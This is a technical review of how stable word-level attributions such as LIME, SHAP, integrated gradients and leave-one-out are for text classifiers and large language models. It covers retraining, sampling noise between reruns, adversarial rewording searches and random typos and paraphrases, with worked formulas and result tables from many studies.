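Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. The scope of this result depends on how they define these three terms. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the higher attribution in that model. It is stable if the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair, with no ties.

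The theorem's only assumption is the Rashomon property, which means that for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model that relies more on $j$ and another that relies more on $k$. For example, if "dull" and "tedious" always occur together in the training data, one training run might yield a model that uses only "dull" and another a model that uses only "tedious". The two models would make the same predictions on any text that follows this pattern.

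The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking must put one of the words first, say "dull", and a stable ranking must do so for both models. But a faithful ranking must put "tedious" first for the model that uses "tedious". Caraker and colleagues also verified the proof with Lean, a program that checks each logical step.

The theorem concerns retraining. It compares different models on the same input text, whereas an auditor who paraphrases a prompt changes the text and keeps the model fixed. (A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, on what attributions can reveal about a fixed model, is a separate result.) The reasoning about retraining would apply to paraphrases only if the model relied more on one of two words in the first version and more on the other in the second. Then no single ranking could be faithful to both versions. Whether this happens for a given pair of texts has to be measured,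 because the retraining theorem does not establish it.

Most of the evidence in the paper comes from models trained on tables of numbers. Caraker and colleagues found unstable feature rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In a breast-cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between retrained models. But in a consumer loan dataset, a borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86 and never swapped, because one mattered about three times as much as the other. They propose averaging attributions over many retrained models and reporting ties where features are interchangeable.

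Caraker and colleagues ran one test on the language model DistilBERT, using the attention each token receives as its score. They examined 59 pairs of neighbouring tokens across ten sentences and called a pair unstable if its order flipped in more than 10% of comparisons. After they added random noise to the attention weights, 88% of pairs were unstable. When they fine-tuned the model from five random seeds, which is much closer to what developers do, 14.5% were unstable, and the rank correlation between whole sentences averaged 0.96. "Not" and "bad" still swapped in 40% of comparisons. They call this test preliminary and do not present it as an extension of the theorem, because attention weights lack the properties the theorem assumes.

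## Variation with nothing changed

LIME and most Shapley estimators draw random subsets of the words, so two runs on the same text can give different scores. A difference in scores between a text and its paraphrase is therefore evidence of instability only if it exceeds the difference between two runs on the original text.

Chatbots add a second source of variation because they sample their answers at random. Gradient and leave-one-out scores for a fixed answer involve neither kind of randomness, so they are the same every time, apart from rounding.

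### How many orderings a ranking needs

One way to estimate Shapley values is to average over a random sample of the possible orders. Suppose two words have true values of 0.10 and 0.08, and each word's contribution varies from order to order with a standard deviation of 0.2. After $m$ orders, each average has an error with a standard deviation of $0.2/\sqrt m$. If the two errors are independent, the probability that the words come out in the wrong order is

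$$P=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.10-0.08}{0.2\sqrt2/\sqrt m}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 24% after 100 orders and about 1% after 1,000. Two runs disagree with each other whenever exactly one of them is wrong, which happens in 36% of cases with 100 orders per run and in 2.5% with 1,000.

Halving the gap between the two values quadruples the number of orders required, and if the values are equal, no number is enough. "Dull" and "tedious" both have a value of 1/2 in the earlier two-word classifier. Each order gives 1 to one of them and 0 to the other, so after any odd number of orders one word, determined by chance, has a higher average.

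That example also violates the assumption of independent errors, because any credit one word gains is lost by the other. If the errors in the numerical case were perfectly opposed like this, the chance of a wrong ranking would be higher, at 31% after 100 sampled orders and 6% after 1,000.

Pairing each order with its reverse removes much of this error. *MAXSHAPLEY* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) includes this technique in a comparison of ways to credit the source documents behind an AI-written answer. On the review "not bad food", a single order gives "not" a score from −0.20 to 0.70, and "bad" scores higher than "not" in three of the six orders. Averaging an order with its reverse always gives "not" between 0.25 and 0.30 and "bad" between 0 and 0.05, so every pair ranks the two words correctly.

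Another option is to keep sampling until the ranking is reliable enough. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) presents a procedure that adaptively adjusts the number of samples for each feature. In a test on 30 predictions from tabular data, with 50 runs each, it kept the error rate of the top-two and top-five rankings below a preset limit of 10% or 20%. Ordinary sampling with the same total budget made more errors and often exceeded the limit.

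### Reruns of LIME and Shapley estimators on text

Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured this variation for a BERT model that classifies restaurant reviews. They explained the model's predictions on 500 reviews, using five random seeds for each, and compared the resulting token rankings. Most of their tests used KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's regression method for estimating Shapley values.

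| Estimator | Rank correlation between runs | Tokens shared by the top fives | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | 0.04 | 0.4 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| Random orders, 25 samples | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

The first three sample sizes are typical of published work. With 200 samples, two explanations of the same review share about one of their top five tokens. The 25 random orders in the last row take longer than 8,000 KernelSHAP samples because each order requires roughly one model call per token. Of the two slowest settings, random orders have the higher rank correlation, but KernelSHAP has the larger overlap among the top tokens.

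The rankings were less stable for longer texts, and much less stable already at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because single words and short phrases can decide the label, and a given phrase is less likely to appear intact in a random subset when there are more words to remove. They trained a second network that predicts the scores directly in less than 50 milliseconds and gives the same result every time. Repeatable scores can still be inaccurate. For example, fixing the random seed of KernelSHAP also makes every run identical, but it does not bring the scores closer to the true Shapley values.

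*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* reports results for LIME both when it is rerun on unedited text and after random synonym swaps. On film reviews averaging 230 tokens, two runs on unedited text for a BERT model shared 83% of their top five words. After the swaps, the overlap was 80%, and for the smaller DistilBERT it went from 83% to 84%. A study without the reruns might have attributed BERT's 20% loss to the synonyms, when nearly all of it came from LIME itself. Synonyms mattered more in sentences averaging 11 tokens, where the overlap in BERT's top two words fell from 87% to 75%. But the procedure allowed at least three replacements per text, which is more than a quarter of a sentence that short.

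These reruns used between 1,500 and 4,500 samples, depending on text length. An earlier study of LIME used only 500, which, according to the paper, made LIME look much less stable under rewording than it is.

Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, explained the decisions of three detectors on documents of 50 to 150 words. They measured agreement between explanations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Five LIME runs on the same document had an alpha of 0.14, compared with 0.39 when a small language model replaced one token and the detector's decision stayed the same. The second figure covers only the unedited parts of the document, so the two are not strictly comparable, but they are not evidence that the edits disturbed LIME more than a rerun would.

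Schoenegger and colleagues also tested Partition SHAP, which arranges the tokens in a fixed hierarchy of groups and calculates a variant of the Shapley value from it. For two of the detectors, its reruns were identical and its alpha stayed above 0.8 after the edits, so the drop from perfect agreement must come entirely from the edits. The third detector, DetectGPT, uses random sampling to classify text, and including it lowered Partition SHAP's average rerun agreement to 0.70.

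The amount of variation also depends on the text. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup posts. For one post, every run selected "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom", while for others the selected words differed between runs. Their classifier was a simple word-counting model, so the variation doesn't require a transformer.

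### TokenSHAP and regenerated answers

Most chatbots draw each token of an answer at random, according to the probabilities the model predicts. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. An analyst who can read these probabilities can avoid this randomness by keeping one answer fixed while the prompt changes. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) does this for models that take both images and text, so only the random choice of subsets varies between runs.

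Some commercial models return only text. The analyst must then generate a new answer for each altered prompt and measure how much it differs from the original one. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, do this in six steps:

1. Split the prompt into $n$ tokens or longer pieces and generate an answer to the full prompt.
2. Write $n$ shortened prompts that each lack one piece, and add a random selection of prompts that lack several.
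3. Generate an answer to each shortened prompt.
4. Compare each new answer with the original one. TF-IDF turns an answer into a list of word counts in which rare words weigh more, and the cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 if their proportions match and 0 if they share no words.
5. For each piece, take the average similarity over the prompts that contain it and subtract the average over the prompts that do not.
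6. Rescale the scores so that they are comparable between prompts.

The similarity in step 4 is based on wording, which can be a poor guide to meaning. "Yes" and "Correct" have a similarity of 0. "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" have a similarity of 0.89 if all words have equal weight.

When the model samples its answers at random, a word that doesn't influence the model can still get a nonzero score, because the answers with and without it differ by chance. The original answer is also sampled, so a second run may produce scores for a different answer. Horovicz and Goldshmidt acknowledge that scores "may slightly vary between runs", but attribute this to the sampling of subsets.

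Despite the name, step 5 does not calculate Shapley values, which weight subsets by their size. If the random selection included every subset, the result would be the Banzhaf value. If only the $n$ prompts that each lack one piece are used, the ranking is the same as under leave-one-out. The published pseudocode always uses only those $n$ prompts, because it takes a minimum where the description calls for a maximum and so never adds random subsets. In the paper's own tests, adding a few subsets could add noise without improving accuracy, and the benefit appeared only once the sample included about 40% of them, which would require more than 400,000 answers for a prompt of 20 pieces.

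Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts to test whether TokenSHAP would give them low scores. The original words scored 0.033 higher on average than the inserted ones. But when they assigned scores at random, the original words still scored 0.017 higher, although the expected difference is zero. Scores that used no information about the model therefore produced about half the difference that TokenSHAP did.

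### Which Shapley axioms survive random answers

Shapley values are popular because of the axioms they satisfy, but the proofs that they satisfy them assume that each subset of the prompt has a single value. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, work out which of three axioms still hold when the model samples a new answer on each call. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the difference between the full prompt's value and the empty prompt's. Symmetry requires equal scores for pieces that contribute equally to every subset, and the null-player axiom requires a score of zero for a piece that never changes the value.

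| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer at every call | no | yes | yes |
| Shapley, stored answer for each subset | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window of neighbouring pieces | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

A prompt with two pieces, A and B, shows why efficiency fails in the first row. The value of "A alone" enters A's score with a weight of +1/2 and B's score with −1/2, so it cancels when the scores are added. If two runs on "A alone" return 0.6 and 0.4, the total is off by 0.1. Reusing the first value restores the cancellation and reduces the number of calls for ten pieces from 10,240 to 1,024.

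The "yes" entries for symmetry and null player assume that the observed values match for every subset, and Naudot and colleagues do not suggest that this is likely in practice. A piece that has no effect on the model's answers would still get a nonzero score most of the time, because the answers with and without it are separate random draws.

Storing the model's answers makes the scores add up within one run, as efficiency requires, but a second run with an empty store uses new answers and gives new scores. Naudot and colleagues warn that storing answers can also make the model look less random than it is. Averaging several answers per subset reduces the variation between runs, but it does not restore efficiency if the model answers again for every calculation. Storing the averages provides both benefits.

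In a small test, GPT-4.1 mini was given lists of four to ten symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The stored-answer scores stayed closest to those of the first variant, which served as the gold standard. The first variant's scores vary randomly between runs, so even a second run of it would not match the gold standard perfectly.

### Comparing distributions of answers

Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, or DBSA, builds the variation between answers into the score. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replace one word at a time with a close synonym and generate many answers to both the original and the altered prompt (40 each by default in their code). They convert the answers into embeddings that capture meaning and calculate the energy distance between the two groups:

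$$E=2\,\bar d(Y,Y')-\bar d(Y,Y)-\bar d(Y',Y')$$

Here $\bar d(Y,Y')$ is the average distance between an answer to the original prompt and an answer to the altered one, and the other two terms are the average distances within each group. If the model's answers vary widely under either wording, all three averages are large and $E$ stays near zero. With averages of 0.3 within each group and 0.4 between them, $E$ is 0.2.

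A permutation test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance this large. It pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, recalculates $E$, and repeats this 500 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a distance at least as large as the observed one.

In an example about a patient with suspected heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues conclude that the model is stable, but their procedure makes a significant result hard to get because it tests several synonyms for each word and averages the p-values. With three independent tests and no real effect, the average falls below 0.05 in only about 0.06% of cases, instead of the intended 5%. If one synonym changed the answers drastically and the other two had p-values of 0.5, the average would be at least 0.33, and the procedure would find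 no significant effect for that word.

Rauba and colleagues also compared the word rankings of seven language models. The correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They take this as evidence that the models are sensitive to different words. Sampling error could also produce low correlations, especially for a prompt in which no word has a detectable effect, because the ranking is then mostly noise. Comparing two separate runs on the same model would show how much of the disagreement comes from sampling error. Rauba and colleagues found that the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fluctuated with few answers per prompt and stabilized with more.

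### Small changes in scores and large changes in rank

The choice of measure also affects how large the variation between reruns appears. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "explanation multiplicity" for substantially different explanations of the same decision. The study concerns SHAP in general and uses three tabular datasets, on income, credit and diabetes, but no language models.

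They used separate random seeds for training the model and running KernelSHAP, so they could vary one and hold the other fixed. On the two smaller datasets, retraining caused most of the variation. On the income data, with about 46,000 records, the trained models were similar, and KernelSHAP caused most of the disagreement. Part of its randomness came from the sample of 50 or 100 records that supplied values for missing features. Text explanations that replace missing words with a fixed token don't have this source of variation.

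The distance between two lists of scores often looked small, while the top three features changed about as much as in a random baseline, which Hwang and colleagues made by slightly shuffling one ranking in two different ways. In the credit data, one feature dominated and the next few had almost equal scores, so tiny errors were enough to reorder them. For example, if one run gives six features the scores 0.300, 0.051, 0.050, 0.049, 0.048 and 0.047, and the next run reverses the last five, the distance between the lists is 0.006, or 2% of the top score. Yet the two top-three sets share only one feature, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.20.

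Features still changed rank between runs when predictions were confident, because their scores varied less but were also smaller. The results of Yang and colleagues show a similar mismatch for text. KernelSHAP with 25 samples had the lowest average squared difference between runs of all the settings, a value that rounds to zero, but its rankings were almost unrelated between runs.

### Repeated runs on the unedited input

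A paraphrase study therefore needs a control in which the same explanation method is run several times on the unedited text. These reruns should use the same number of samples, temperature and measure of agreement as the comparison with the paraphrase. If the method regenerates answers, the reruns have to regenerate them too. Running the method several times on the paraphrase as well shows whether its explanations vary more than the original's. If explanations agree less across the two texts than within each text, that is evidence that the paraphrase had an effect.

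The control can change the conclusion. In the numerical case with 100 orders, the two words swap places in 36% of reruns, so a 36% flip rate under paraphrase would be no evidence of any effect. With KernelSHAP at 200 samples, even a paraphrase that left the true Shapley values unchanged would show a rank correlation of only about 0.16. Using 8,000 samples raises this correlation to 0.63, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

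Fixing the random seed makes reruns on the original agree perfectly, but it is not a substitute for measuring sampling error. A paraphrase with a different number of tokens leads to different random subsets even under the same seed. The sampling error would then appear only in the comparison with the paraphrase, where it would look like an effect of the wording.

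## Searches for rewordings that change the explanation but not the prediction

A sentiment classifier labelled "press the delete key", a text from a collection of short film reviews, negative with 99% confidence. It also labelled "hit the delete key" negative, with 95% confidence, but the attributions for the two versions had a correlation of −0.05. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) published this pair in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*. They found it with a program that tries one substitute word after another and keeps those that change the attribution most. Several groups built such programs in 2021 and 2022, borrowing the technique from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer.

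### The search problem

For a text $x$ of $n$ words with attribution $\phi(x)$, the program looks for the reworded text $\tilde x$ that solves

$$\max_{\tilde x}\; D\big(\phi(x),\phi(\tilde x)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat y(\tilde x)=\hat y(x),\quad \mathrm{sim}(x,\tilde x)\ge\delta,\quad \#\{i:\tilde x_i\neq x_i\}\le\rho n$$

$D$ is a distance between explanations, $\hat y$ is the predicted label, and $\rho$ is the largest share of words that may change. Similarity in meaning, sim, is usually computed with a sentence encoder, a network that turns each sentence into a vector so that sentences can be compared. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) define the robustness of an attribution as 1 minus this maximum, with $D$ scaled from 0 to 1. If no permitted rewording changes the attribution, its robustness is 1. If the worst rewording reduces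 the correlation between the original and new attributions to zero, the robustness is 0.5.

Checking every rewording is impossible. A sentence of 20 words with 15 candidate substitutes for each has about 249 million versions with up to four words replaced. The programs therefore work greedily:

1. Rank the words, for example by how much the attribution changes when each one is blanked out.
2. List near-synonyms of the first word, usually its nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings designed to keep antonyms apart.
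3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech or that change the predicted label.
4. Compute the attribution with each remaining candidate in place, and keep the one that moves it most.
5. Go on to the next word until the limit is reached.

For the 20-word sentence, this takes at most 320 attributions, 20 for the ranking and 300 for the candidates. A greedy search can miss the combination that changes the explanation most, so the true worst case may be worse than the one it finds.

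### The 86% result

In *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models*, Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues (2022) report that small edits greatly changed the explanations for up to 86% of the sentences they tested. They used integrated gradients to explain a RoBERTa model's predictions on 872 film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset. They counted an attack as successful if the predicted label stayed the same and the cosine similarity between the attribution scores before and after the edits fell below a threshold, which they give as 0.6 in one place and 0.5 in another.

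| Type of edit | Successful attacks | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | 86.0% | 1.8 |
| Synonym | 67.1% | 1.6 |
| Inflection (tense, number) | 39.5% | 2.0 |
| Deletion | 32.1% | 3.0 |

The abstract's "up to 86%" is therefore the figure for misspellings, which targeted the word with the highest score. In one sentence, "astounding" became "astoumding". If the model no longer recognises its most important word, it has to base the same label on other words, and a faithful attribution should then change. Atmakuri and colleagues suggest something similar. For deletion, they instead removed the words with the lowest scores, and removing one word succeeded for only 7% of sentences. The table therefore compares edits that differ in which words they target as well as in kind.

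### Searched and random replacements

Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) included a useful control in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, replacing words with near-synonyms picked at random. For integrated gradients on DistilBERT and SST-2, with fewer than 10% of the words replaced, the rank correlation with the original attribution averaged 0.65 after a search and 0.80 after random choices. With 10% to 20% of the words replaced, random choices lowered the average to 0.64, so the search had about the same effect as replacing another tenth of the words at random.

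Sinha and colleagues also found that a rewording can keep the predicted label while sharply reducing the model's confidence. When "A sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", the model still called it negative, but its confidence fell from 98% to 57%. Falling confidence doesn't explain all of the change in attributions, though. RoBERTa's average confidence stayed at 98% with four words replaced, yet after light edits its attributions had changed as much as DistilBERT's. A BERT model trained to keep its predictions under word swaps had less stable attributions than either, at 0.53 after light edits. Sinha and colleagues did not test the same model without that training, so the cause is unclear.

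Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, covering six kinds of network, including BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and five datasets whose average text lengths ranged from 22 to 919 words. They explained the predictions with plain gradients, integrated gradients and attention weights. Their program, TextExplanationFooler, always lowered the correlations more than random replacement did. No network was clearly more robust than the others under the two gradient methods. Attention weights were more stable in the transformers than in the older networks, and in BERT the later layers were less stable than the earlier ones.

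The program's effect comes mostly from finding the right substitute, and much less from finding the right word to replace. When it went through the words in random order, it did slightly worse, but when it chose the synonyms at random, it did only slightly better than fully random replacement. Rewordings found for one model also changed the attributions of other models, although by less.

### Which methods were most stable

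Two studies ran comparable searches on several attribution methods. Yin and colleagues replaced up to four words in each of 200 texts per dataset and allowed the predicted probability to change by at most 0.1. *Can We Really Trust Explanations?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) used 500 texts and a looser condition, requiring that the predicted label stay the same. The table gives average Spearman correlations for BERT. The columns for up to four words come from the first study, and the columns for one word come from the second.

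| Method | SST-2, up to 4 words | Yelp, up to 4 words | AG News, up to 4 words | SST-2, 1 word | IMDB, 1 word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| LIME | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
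| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 | – | – |

On every dataset Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested, integrated gradients was more stable than leave-one-out, and leave-one-out was more stable than gradient times input. Their conclusion that removal methods such as leave-one-out are more stable than gradient methods therefore does not hold for integrated gradients, which is a gradient method. They use the name "Vanilla Gradient" for gradient times input, their least stable method, whereas Yin and colleagues use it for the gradient norm, one of their most stable.

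Yin and colleagues also removed the highest-scoring words and measured how far the model's score fell. On SST-2, it fell by 0.37 for words chosen by the gradient norm and by 0.56 for words chosen by LIME, so the gradient norm, though more stable, was worse at finding the words that the prediction depended on.

The results disagree most about LIME, probably because it samples at random. The row of random scores shows how this can happen. Two random rankings have a correlation of zero on average, but a search keeps the lowest correlation it finds. For a text of 120 words, the average length of the Yelp reviews, correlations between random rankings have a standard deviation of 0.09, and the lowest of 200 tries averages −0.25. A search can exploit LIME's sampling error in the same way. Yin and colleagues gave LIME between 100 and 800 samples, so the scores for each candidate rewording contained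 new sampling error, and the search could keep the rewording whose error lowered the correlation most.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues do not state how many samples they used or whether they fixed the random seed. With a fixed seed, LIME would remove mostly the same positions from both versions, because replacing one word with another doesn't change the length. Much of the sampling error would then cancel out.

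When a search uses a noisy attribution method, a single rerun on the original text is too weak a control. A fairer control would recompute the attribution of the selected rewording with new samples, or take the largest change in attribution across as many reruns on the original as the search had candidates.

*Are Your Explanations Reliable?* reduces the noise by using larger samples. Its program, XAIFooler, also leaves the highest-ranked words unchanged, since replacing them would change the explanation anyway. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently", and "joint", from the phrase "joint pain", dropped from third place to eleventh. The average effect was smaller. For BERT on long film reviews, the overlap in LIME's top five words averaged 72% after a search and 80% after random swaps. On the shortest texts, the overlap in its top two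 words averaged 71% and 75%, respectively.

Some of XAIFooler's successes come from the way LIME treats repeated words. In a tweet that already contained "thinking", the program changed "think" to "thinking", and "thinking" rose from fifth place to first in LIME's ranking. LIME removes all copies of a word together, so after the edit the two words shared one score instead of having separate scores.

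### Substitutes that change the meaning

A changed explanation is evidence of instability only if the edit should not have mattered, and many published word substitutions do not meet that condition. Yin and colleagues print a news item in which the price of a stake in some shopping malls changes from billions to trillions and General Motors becomes "comprehensive motors". The model's score did not change, and the rank correlation between the two explanations was 0.32. In an example from Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, "rumsfeld" becomes "clinton" and the correlation falls below 0.2. They also compiled their search program's most common replacements into lists that can be used without access to the model under attack. The list for news replaces "reuters" with "goldman" and "oil" with "tar".

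Yin and colleagues partly answer this objection. Their definition of stability requires similar explanations for any two texts that the model scores nearly the same, whether or not a reader considers the texts similar. But two texts with the same score can have different correct explanations, as in the "dull" and "tedious" example. The definition is also little help to an auditor who wants to know whether harmless edits change the explanation.

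In their later paper, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues object that the worst-case definition treats a barely noticeable edit and a clumsy one alike. They divide by the size of the edit, as the local Lipschitz ratio does:

$$k(x)=\max_{\tilde x}\frac{D\big(\phi(x),\phi(\tilde x)\big)}{d_s(x,\tilde x)}$$

Here $d_s$ is a distance between the texts, based either on sentence encoders or on how much less predictable the text becomes to a language model. A higher $k$ means a less robust attribution. Changing "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key" gives an attribution distance of 0.525, a sentence similarity of 0.98, and a $k$ of 30. TextExplanationFooler instead replaced "press" with "newspaper", a synonym in another sense, which gives a similarity of 0.80 and a $k$ of only 1.1.

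Their new program, TransformerExplanationAttack, blanks out words and replaces them using a language model trained to fill such gaps. For most combinations of model and attribution method, it raised the estimates of $k$ by 30% to 50% with the sentence encoders, and by 50% to 150% with the measure of predictability. The classifiers and attribution methods had not changed, so the estimate of $k$ depends on the search as well as on the attribution.

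The ratio also depends heavily on the encoder. Raising the similarity from 0.98 to 0.99 halves the distance and doubles $k$. A word that fits the gap may also differ in meaning from the one it replaces. In a sports headline, the program changed "week" to "playoffs" and "streak" to "steelers", and the encoder gave the two versions a similarity of 0.97. Atmakuri and colleagues had tried filling gaps with BERT but stopped because the suggestions were often unrelated to the original word.

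Human judgements are rarer. Yang, Zhang and colleagues asked four postgraduates to rate how similar in meaning the reworded texts were to the originals, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). For BERT on SST-2, the average was about 2.7 with one word replaced and about 2.2 with three. The one-word results are therefore the most trustworthy in these studies, and they also show the smallest changes in the explanations.

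### What a success rate depends on

A success rate such as 86% also means little without the similarity measure and threshold used to decide whether an explanation changed. When Burger and colleagues attacked LIME explanations of symptom descriptions, their success rate under the Jaccard index was 6% at a similarity threshold of 30%, 52% at 40%, 98% at 50% and 100% at 60%. Under the version of rank-biased overlap that puts most weight on the top words, the rate rose only from 6% to 24% over the same range.

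Even a well-defined success rate does not measure how often users will run into the problem. Suppose one near-synonym in 100 changes the top word of an explanation. A user who makes one such replacement has a 1% chance of seeing a change, while a program that tries 300 independent replacements has a 95% chance of finding at least one. The searches prove that such rewordings exist for many texts, which matters when someone has a reason to look for them, as an applicant might to hide what a decision rests on. Measuring how often ordinary edits change the top word requires a different kind of study.

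The reworded texts are also less natural than the originals, with phrases such as "a occasionally exasperating flick". Sinha and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model predicts less well. On SST-2, it rose from 131 for the original sentences to about 286 for the rewordings their search selected.

### Large decoder models

The transformers in all these searches are small classifiers with at most about 125 million parameters, and most are encoders of the BERT family. Nobody appears to have published the same kind of search on a large decoder model, and the amount of computation required may be part of the reason. In 2025, Burger and colleagues still used DistilBERT, and they left out long film reviews because the attacks would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor. At 1,500 LIME samples per explanation, the 320 explanations for a 20-word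 sentence require 480,000 calls to the model.

A decoder would also need a different constraint, because a chatbot's answer may change by a few words with each small edit, while a two-label classifier keeps its label under most such edits. A search could hold the answer fixed and limit the change in its log-probability, much as Yin and colleagues limit the change in a classifier's probability.

Recent work on decoders comes close to such a search. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) searches for word substitutions that change Llama-3-8B-Instruct's prediction. Before the label changes, the search produces reworded texts with the original prediction, the kind that a search on explanations would need. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) tests an attribution method on models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. One of its edits replaces the passage containing the answer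 with a plausible alternative, such as a different unit, so the correct explanation may change too.

*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) presents a method for finding which of a user's messages led a chatbot to an unsafe answer. When every user message was replaced with a paraphrase meant to keep its meaning, the method's F1 score for picking out the right messages (a combined measure of misses and false alarms, with a maximum of 100) fell from 61.9 to 46.9. The test did not search for the paraphrases that would lower the score most.

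## Typos, reordering and paraphrase in ordinary use

People rarely mistype or rephrase something in order to change an explanation, so estimating how often such edits do change it requires making them at random and counting every case, including those where the explanation stays the same. Zhang and colleagues at Workday, a business-software company, did this for small encoders and large decoders. They ran the study because auditors had objected to the encoders' explanations in the company's HR and compliance screening, where correcting a typo changed the stated reason for a risk flag.

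### Six models and 64,800 edited texts

Zhang and colleagues took 200 texts from each of three datasets: the film-review sentences of SST-2, news items from AG News, and full-length film reviews from IMDB. They made six types of edit:

- swapping neighbouring characters
- deleting characters
- replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database
- deleting words
- shuffling words within a short window
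- translating the text into German and back

Each type of edit had three severities, changing 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters or words. This gave 3,600 edited texts per model and dataset, and 64,800 cases in total for the six models. For each case they computed leave-one-out scores before and after the edit and compared the top words. The decoders received a fixed prompt asking for a label, and the target score was the probability of that label relative to the other labels. No step after the edits involves random sampling, so the scores need no control for variation between reruns.

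| Model | Parameters | Flip rate, SST-2 | AG News | IMDB | Average | Top-5 overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 0.413 | 0.422 | 0.590 | 0.475 | 0.62 |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 0.282 | 0.504 | 0.607 | 0.465 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.168 | 0.147 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.189 | 0.150 | 0.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 0.146 | 0.051 | 0.159 | 0.119 | 0.87 |
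| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.102 | 0.031 | 0.115 | 0.083 | 0.89 |

The encoders average 0.470 and the decoders 0.125, which is 73% lower. These rates include cases where the edit changed the predicted label. Without those cases, BERT's rate falls only to 0.471 and Llama 70B's to 0.075.

Chance in the choice of texts cannot explain a gap this large. Zhang and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.574 to 0.607 for BERT on IMDB, the width expected from 3,600 independent cases. But the cases come from only 200 reviews, each edited 18 times, so the true interval could be up to four times as wide. It would still be far above the decoders' rates. The differences among the decoders are less certain.

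### Flip rates by type of edit

| Edit | Encoders | Decoders |
|---|---|---|
| Word deletion | 0.834 | 0.198 |
| Word shuffling | 0.692 | 0.221 |
| Character swaps and deletions | about 0.62 | about 0.15 |
| Synonyms and back-translation | 0.027 to 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.022 |

(For character edits, Zhang and colleagues give only the percentage difference between the model families. The approximate rates here follow from the overall averages.)

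The character edits are much heavier than ordinary typos. A 230-word IMDB review has about 1,300 characters, so the lightest setting introduces about 65 errors and the heaviest about 260. A five-letter word has a 23% chance of at least one error at the lightest setting and a 67% chance at the heaviest. None of the settings matches the case that bothered the auditors, in which a user corrects one typo in a long text.

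The number of edited words is the severity times the length in words, rounded down, so a sentence of fewer than 20 words is not edited at the 5% setting. Many SST-2 sentences are that short. They count as stable, which lowers every model's instability rate on SST-2.

Word deletion also forces some flips, because when the top word is deleted, even a faithful explanation must rank another word first. Averaged over deletion rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, this happens in up to 12% of cases. That is a small part of the encoders' 83% flip rate, but it could account for more than half of the decoders' 20%.

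Shuffling keeps all the words but can change their combined meaning, as when "not" moves from one adjective to another. It may also reveal a bias in the attribution method itself. *Explanation Bias is a Product* tests attribution methods on two transformers for lexical bias (a preference for certain words) and position bias (a preference for certain places in the text). It finds that a model that scores high on one bias tends to score low on the other. If a method gives higher scores to the start of a text regardless of which words are there, moving a word will change its score even when the model uses the word in the same way.

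### How the study matched words

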